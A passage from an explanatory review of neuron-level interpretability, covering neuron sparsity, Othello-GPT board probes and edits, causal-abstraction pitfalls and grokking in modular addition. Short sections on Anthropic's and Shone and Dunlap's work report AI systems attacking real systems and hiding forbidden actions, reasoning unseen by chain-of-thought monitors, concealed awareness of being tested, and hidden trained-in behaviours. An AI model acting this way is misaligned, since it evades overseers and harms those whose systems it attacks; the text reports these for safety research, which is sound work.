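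Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The three other families of dense models (those without separate experts) showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

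| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at one per second would take more than three days without a break, and that would cover only a single token. Even if every one of those neurons were readable, the prediction would still be too complicated for anyone to follow in full. Lipton observed the same of linear models with very many inputs.

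The circuit of about 200 neurons for choosing a verb is consistent with this, because it accounts only for the choice between two forms of the same verb. Keeping the overall loss low requires preserving all the information the model uses to predict what comes next, including topic, style and spelling. Explaining one behaviour may therefore take far fewer neurons than the table suggests.

The measure also becomes stricter as models improve. A 2.9% increase allows 0.087 of extra loss if a model starts at 3.0, but only 0.058 if it starts at 2.0. Larger models usually have lower losses, so this tighter limit may account for part of the rise in the table. It seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise, but a comparison that allowed every model the same absolute increase in loss would show how much the limit contributes.

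inneratom-ai also found that the original figure of 7.8% makes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B look sparser than it is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose to about 18%. If all the active neurons compete in one ranking, the model can stay within the same limit with 12%. That is still a small share, but the dense models in the study generally give a less flattering picture.

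The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, and if those are similar, its neurons will respond to few distinct tokens regardless of what they have learned. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity, using k-means instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The effect could be smaller there because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

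None of these results measures whether people can describe the neurons. A labelling study announced by inneratom-ai would address that question more directly by testing Cammarata's figure of 90%.

### The text behind a description

Explanations of neurons also change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021. Shone and Dunlap cite this finding as part of the reason researchers turned away from neurons. For example, in a collection of documents that never mentions the Titanic, the Titanic neuron would probably activate most strongly on other voyages or on steam engines. Someone who saw only those documents might label it "steamships" and get good scores on more text from the same collection.

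testingthewaters (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, raises the same issue about the new work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which texts Cammarata's and Tigges's teams used and listing several kinds that would be harder. They include patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The post reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that descriptions fail on such texts. But its argument for testing them is good, because researchers want interpretability mainly for situations where they can't already guess what a model will do. testingthewaters proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

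In one result that goes beyond ordinary text, Tigges and colleagues report that a model used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised quirks of that collection. But because the test uses text chosen to fit the description, it would not show whether the same neuron is also active for an unrelated reason in, say, a prompt written to defeat a safeguard.

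Describing a neuron by its output partly avoids the problem, because the vector the neuron adds is fixed in the weights and doesn't vary with the dataset. However, the J-lens averages over text, so the description still depends somewhat on the choice of data.

### Crowding in the residual stream

Even if most neurons in language models have one main function, the argument that networks must store more features than they have neurons may still hold for the residual stream, where Linsefors expects the crowding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, while the MLP blocks together have more than 450,000 neurons.

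A neuron can still detect a feature in the stream when some other active features overlap with it. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. Suppose that 100 other features are active with strength 1. Their overlaps with the given feature's direction partly cancel, which leaves noise of about √100/64, or 0.16. Noise of this size is too small to activate a neuron that responds only when the signal exceeds 0.5. With 4,000 other active features, the noise would be about 1, as large as the signal.

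Superposition among the MLP neurons would add further noise, and Linsefors argues that correcting the resulting errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. The argument applies to well-trained models close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

Linsefors also points out that VPD, a method developed at Goodfire for dividing a model's weights into parts, yielded fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, we would expect more parts than neurons. This is suggestive evidence against superposition, but such a method could merge separate parts or miss ones that rarely matter.

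If Linsefors is right, individual neurons could be fairly easy to interpret while the information passing between them remains hard to read. We could describe what a neuron adds to the stream, but it would still be difficult to work out which later parts of the model use that contribution and what else they read at the same time. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neuron outputs keep their meaning across layers makes this look more manageable. None of the neuron audits describe what attention does, although it also reads from the stream and writes to it.

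### What readable neurons do not yet give

The best-known criticisms of Cammarata's essay concern how much follows from it. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's article on the essay, adds some detail to the objections of Potts, Hilton and Nanda. Potts, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, also said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Hilton wrote that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and said he was not offering a full solution.

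The article appeared three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which make "hunch" a less fitting word. Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models is harder to answer. It is compatible with the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because the two figures measure different things. Two neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain more than 200 million pairs of neurons, one from each layer. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out which of these pairs matter, when and why, to explain how the model works.

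Nanda's view that the work doesn't change the overall picture much fits a decision his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already made. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by experiment. Given these aims, readable neurons are valuable to the team only if they help solve such a problem.

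There is some evidence that neurons in large language models can be useful for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add, then tried to use them for safety work on open models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

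Neurons also helped show what further training had done to a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the training, which helped an auditor discover behaviours deliberately hidden in the model. They also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Nobody had to train a dictionary or collect labels to use the neurons, which is a practical advantage of structure already in the network.

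Even so, Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the groups that had invested most in complete explanations, has changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team's main goal used to be to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

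Lindsey's reasons show what the team needs from interpretability. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning could miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A catalogue of neurons could help, but investigators would still have to find the few that mattered among the hundreds of thousands that may be active on each token, and find them quickly enough to be useful.

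Anthropic has made more progress by translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a vector from the residual stream in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from that description alone. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

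This method doesn't require people to understand any individual neuron. Its training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but doesn't explicitly reward readability or faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Tools that turn activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

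## A model of Othello moves that tracks the board

It is hard to say what a search through a language model's activations has missed, because nobody has a list of everything the model ought to represent. In a board game, the position determines which moves are legal, and a short program can work out the position from the moves so far. Researchers can therefore give a network only lists of moves and check its activations against the true position at every step.

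Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

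Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained without the games that began with one of them, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

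### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations of one layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. Their nonlinear probe has a layer of hidden neurons in between, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

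| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Judged by the linear probes, training appears to make almost no difference. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its token has appeared, and even random layers preserve some of that information. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the disc colours at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that are occupied, or about 24% of all squares. All three linear probes have error rates close to this, so they may have learned where the discs are but very little about their colours.

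The nonlinear probes could recover the colours only from the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

### Editing the board

A network could represent the board without using it, so Li and colleagues tried to change the represented board and see whether the predicted moves changed too. They chose one disc, say a white one, and held the probe's weights fixed. They then used gradient descent to adjust the network's activations until the probe reported a black disc on that square:

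x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, α is the step size, and L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also take in information from before the edit and can partly undo it.

If the altered board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board. The edit reduced this to 0.12. On a second set of boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained these positions, so the network can't have memorized which moves usually follow them.

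### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler code for the board by changing the labels from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Their linear probes were right on at most 75.0% of squares with the old labels and on 99.6% with the new ones, slightly better than the nonlinear probes' 98.7%.

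A linear probe cannot always recover the old labels, black and white, from a representation of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe computes am + bt + k and classifies the disc as black when the total is positive. The totals for the two black cases are a + b + k and −a − b + k, and those for the two white cases are a − b + k and −a + b + k. Each pair adds up to 2k, so for the probe to be right every time, 2k would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining m with t, but it then does part of the computation itself.

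The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task, because Othello's rules are the same for both players. A network that tracks them can use one rule where a network that tracked colours would need two. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that copy information only from the current player's moves or only from the opponent's.

Editing also became simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

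So a researcher who used only linear probes and asked only about black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT had learned little about the board. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". Whether a code counts as linear also depends on what one expects it to represent. They imagine a network that computes gravity and might naturally store the square of a distance. That code would be nonlinear for distance but linear for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

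The new labels may also need revision. Using separate probes for every square doesn't reflect that squares and colours are distinct concepts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure that the probes have in common. The basic finding seems to extend beyond this network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

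### How much of the work does the probe do?

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the answer instead of finding it in the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about Othello-GPT, suggesting that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

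Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. "Dog" might get label 12 and "run" label 31, and each word keeps its label wherever it appears. There is no pattern to find, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A nonlinear probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also scored 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The nonlinear probe could therefore have got most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

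Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word already contain the information needed to look up its label, so high control accuracy would partly reflect the network. This seems right, and it means selectivity is better for comparing probes on the same activations than for measuring how much a network has learned.

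Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a problem. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

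On an untrained version of Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe got a quarter of the squares wrong. It should have done well there too if it could compute the board from leftover information about the moves. The linear probe is stronger evidence that the trained network computes the board, because a weighted sum can't compute which discs a move has flipped.

Nanda and colleagues' own untrained baseline is harder to interpret. It was right on only 34 to 37% of squares, which is worse than always answering "empty". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a better comparison. Garg measures a floor, which is how well simple inputs predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. A probe's result is then

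(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1.0, a probe that scores 0.9 has recovered 75% of the gap. For Othello, one possible floor is the score from a board on which players place discs but never flip them. Garg re-examined four well-known claims based on probes, including the claim that a model represents the Othello board, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained the probe results behind others.

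### When any algorithm fits any network

Interventions are supposed to avoid the problem with probes, because the network itself has to produce the changed output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions can have the same problem.

They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name.

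To test the match, researchers learn an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the algorithm's variable. The researchers run the network on a second sentence, in which the first person is the giver, and copy the values of those coordinates into the run on the first sentence. They then convert the coordinates back into activations and let the network finish. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer.

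Earlier work mostly used linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
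4. The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap. If some activations produce that answer, the map can supply them. The network then appears to follow the algorithm even though the map did the computation.

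The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on the sentences about names with randomly initialised Pythia models, and more than 80% with a small untrained network on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal. The largest Pythia model tested began to learn the names task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched it almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

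A perfect score did not always mean that the map generalized. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data. Testing on new material is therefore a partial defence, though Sutter and colleagues also found maps that worked on unseen examples more like the training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that every network implements every algorithm only if the translation is "completely unconstrained".

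But it is hard to choose a constraint. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They admit they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps. In Othello-GPT, linear probes missed the board when researchers trained them to classify pieces by colour, but the researchers would have learned very little from a method flexible enough to find anything.

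This criticism applies less to the board edits. Sutter and colleagues trained each map to make the network give the algorithm's answer after a swap. Li and colleagues trained their probes only to decode the board from the network's activations, then edited the activations until the decoded board changed. Neither step used the moves that would be legal on the new board, so the network's prediction of those moves is evidence about the network and not a product of the fitting. Nanda and colleagues' edits are even more constrained because they add one fixed direction per square.

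### A bag of heuristics

Evidence that a network represents the board doesn't show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many small rules rather than a single compact algorithm. Roughly, one rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule makes mistakes when B4 or C4 already had a different owner than the rule assumes, and later layers correct these mistakes.

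The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. An empty square is a legal move if a line of the opponent's discs runs from it to one of the player's own. The board has 1,036 such patterns. For 75.2% of them, the report found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern almost perfectly, often along with others that make the same move legal. But ablating one of these neurons usually had a small effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the relevant move by an average of 1.5%. The report's conclusion is a best guess and does not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

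Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test the rules, they ablated the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal (the target positions) with positions where another pattern did. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.76% of the others. The rules therefore matter, but in most positions the network still gave the move some probability, from which Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms are also involved.

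Some of those mechanisms may be more general than local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes how attention copies the colours of squares from earlier moves. Singh and colleagues also cite circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit their trees.

Commenters on the 2024 report questioned whether "bag of heuristics" is a fair contrast with "algorithm". The obvious way to track the board is to update it after every move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a layer can't use its own output for earlier moves when it processes the current one, so the model has to do much of the work in parallel. One commenter suggested that if a computer ran all the checks in an ordinary program for finding legal moves at once, they might look like a mass of unrelated local rules, even though a few lines of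 code had generated them.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that the network has no real method, but the method still isn't compact. To understand the network in full, someone would have to study its many rules and how they correct one another, even though the board those rules produce is easy to read.

The network probably chooses moves using both its representation of the board and a simpler shortcut. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in these positions still changed its predictions, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

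### The board or just the legal moves

If a network had learned the board in a deeper sense, new tasks about the board should be easier for it to learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little further on new data. They created 100 small datasets, each of which gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, so two sequences of moves leading to the same board always had the same label. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, then looked at its answers for other sequences.

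A network scores well on the first measure if it gives the same answer to different move sequences that lead to the same board, and on the second if it often gives different answers when the boards differ. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The untrained networks started from random weights and learned only from the small datasets. All the designs except the transformer process a game one move at a time.

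| Design | Same board: untrained | Same board: trained on Othello | Different boards: untrained | Different boards: trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello helped four of the five designs treat equal boards alike, but it made no difference to how well the transformer did this. It also made all five designs more likely to treat different boards as the same.

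Vafa and colleagues think the networks group boards by their legal next moves. Two boards can differ in a disc that affects no legal move, and a network trained to predict legal moves can do so without telling them apart. All five designs confused different boards more often when the boards had the same legal moves, which supports this explanation. Also, when the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

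This result and the probes' accuracy of more than 99% of squares can both hold, because the two methods measure different things. A probe shows that the board is available in some layer. Fine-tuning shows which of the available features the network relies on when it has only 100 examples to learn from, and features close to the output, such as the legal moves, may have an advantage. Vafa and colleagues also trained their own, larger transformer, so it isn't certain that Othello-GPT would behave the same way. An experimenter could check by probing and fine-tuning the same network, then training a new output layer directly on the activations where the board is most readable. If that version generalised well, the board would be present but ordinary fine-tuning would not be using it.

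The measure may also account for part of the low score for different boards. A network that represented every square perfectly would have very similar activations for two boards that differ by one disc. It might reasonably give both boards the same answer, which would lower its score. The transformer's failure to improve on equal boards is harder to attribute to the measure.

Vafa and colleagues found a starker failure in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The formulas that best described its answers did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and they differed between samples of solar systems. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

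*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the transformer lacked some simple built-in assumptions. Its original design divided space into thousands of separate tokens, without encoding which positions were close together. The paper makes the representation of space smooth and stable, and limits how many past positions the network can use. With a long history, the transformer fits the geometry of the whole orbit, as Kepler did, but with a short one it learns to compute the next position from forces. The added assumptions contain very little physics, but engineers had to supply them because good predictions alone had not produced the Newtonian model.

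## A small network that adds with trigonometry

Researchers understand how small networks do modular addition much better than they understand how Othello-GPT works out the board. Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. Each number was a separate token, so the inputs didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

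The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Memorised answers don't help with new pairs, so the network must have found a method that works for all of them.

### Adding angles

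The method places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Let p be the number at which sums wrap around. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network then works roughly as follows:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of wa and of wb.
2. Multiply them to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
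3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. Do this at several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network doesn't need a separate step for wrapping, because going around the circle a whole number of times doesn't change a cosine. If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. For c = 2, a + b − c is 7, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so each cosine has the same value as it would if a + b − c were 0.

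| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Score at k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough in principle, since the correct answer always scores highest, but with p = 113 the margin can be tiny. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to almost 0, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

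### Testing the explanation

The researchers found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. When they applied it to the vectors that represent the 113 input numbers, only six frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

The same frequencies appeared at every later stage. The weights that turn neuron activations into answer scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies. Along these directions, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

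Nanda and colleagues then altered the network to check whether it depended on this structure.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the answer scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without the ten directions. Keeping only the parts in the explanation improved its performance, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

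Few explanations of a network have passed tests this strict. These tests check the intermediate steps as well as the output, which is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by explanatory faithfulness. Even so, some details of the model remained unclear, according to a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the online post that first described this work.

### Why training finds it

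The algorithm formed gradually, even though test accuracy jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by removing the five frequencies at different points in training and measuring how much worse the network did on pairs it had already learned. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies hurt performance more and more, so the network was increasingly relying on the new algorithm even though its test results had not improved. Over the next few thousand passes, it shed the memorised answers and the test loss fell sharply.

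They attribute the change to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric method, so the penalty favours this readable algorithm once the network has begun to form it. Their networks never generalised on this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

When the researchers used dropout instead of weight decay, the network still learned to generalise, but its number vectors were spread over many more frequencies. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows that without weight decay, grokking sometimes starts and then abruptly stops because rounding errors in computing the output probabilities leave many examples with a gradient of zero. Weight decay may therefore help partly by preventing these rounding errors.

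*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically, for simplified networks, why each neuron settles on one frequency, which weight decay doesn't explain. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strong, with its input and output waves well aligned, grows fastest and eventually dominates. Each neuron's output is still an unreliable indicator of the answer, but neurons with the same frequency have waves shifted by different amounts, so many of their errors cancel. This supports the premise that training can place reusable parts on individual neurons, at least for this task.

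How many neurons take part depends on the training procedure. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and studied a layer of 256 neurons. With ordinary training, the computation was spread over the equivalent of 154 equally important neurons. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, this number rose to 254. The algorithm was the same, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

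### Multiplication in a different order

A Fourier transform is not useful if the numbers are in the wrong order. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 113 instead of adding. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this task seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. An ordinary Fourier transform gave Nguyen the same impression, since none of the 512 neurons had most of its activity at a single frequency.

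But replacing each number with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The logarithm of 2 is 2, because 3² = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the logarithm of 6 is 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their logarithms to get 5, then looks up 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5.

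When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their logarithms and applied the Fourier transform again, 496 of the 512 neurons each had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency. Only four frequencies were strong in the number vectors. The network used the same trigonometry as the addition network, applied to logarithms. About 80% of training runs with different random seeds gave this result.

Ordinary training gave these networks an almost exact structure, with features such as "the cosine of 14 times the logarithm of a", which would never appear on a list of everyday concepts. People can understand these features with some mathematics but would be unlikely to recognise them on sight. Researchers had to guess the mathematics before they could find them, much as finding the Othello board with linear probes depended on testing for "mine" and "yours".

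A method that requires a guess could also find structure that isn't there, as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did in untrained networks. That seems unlikely here, because the ordering by logarithm comes from the rules of multiplication and Nguyen did not adjust it to fit the network.

### The clock and the pizza

Knowing the mathematics behind a task doesn't tell us which algorithm a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), networks with slightly different designs appeared to solve modular addition in different ways. The researchers called the algorithm described above the "clock" and a new one the "pizza".

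Both place the numbers around a circle. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The line is harder to identify when the midpoint is close to the centre, which happens when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The scores for answer c are

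clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 7 and k = 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6. The pizza gives the correct answer a score of 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. At k = 2, the pizza's score for 3 + 6 is 0.90, so using several frequencies makes up for the low score at k = 1.

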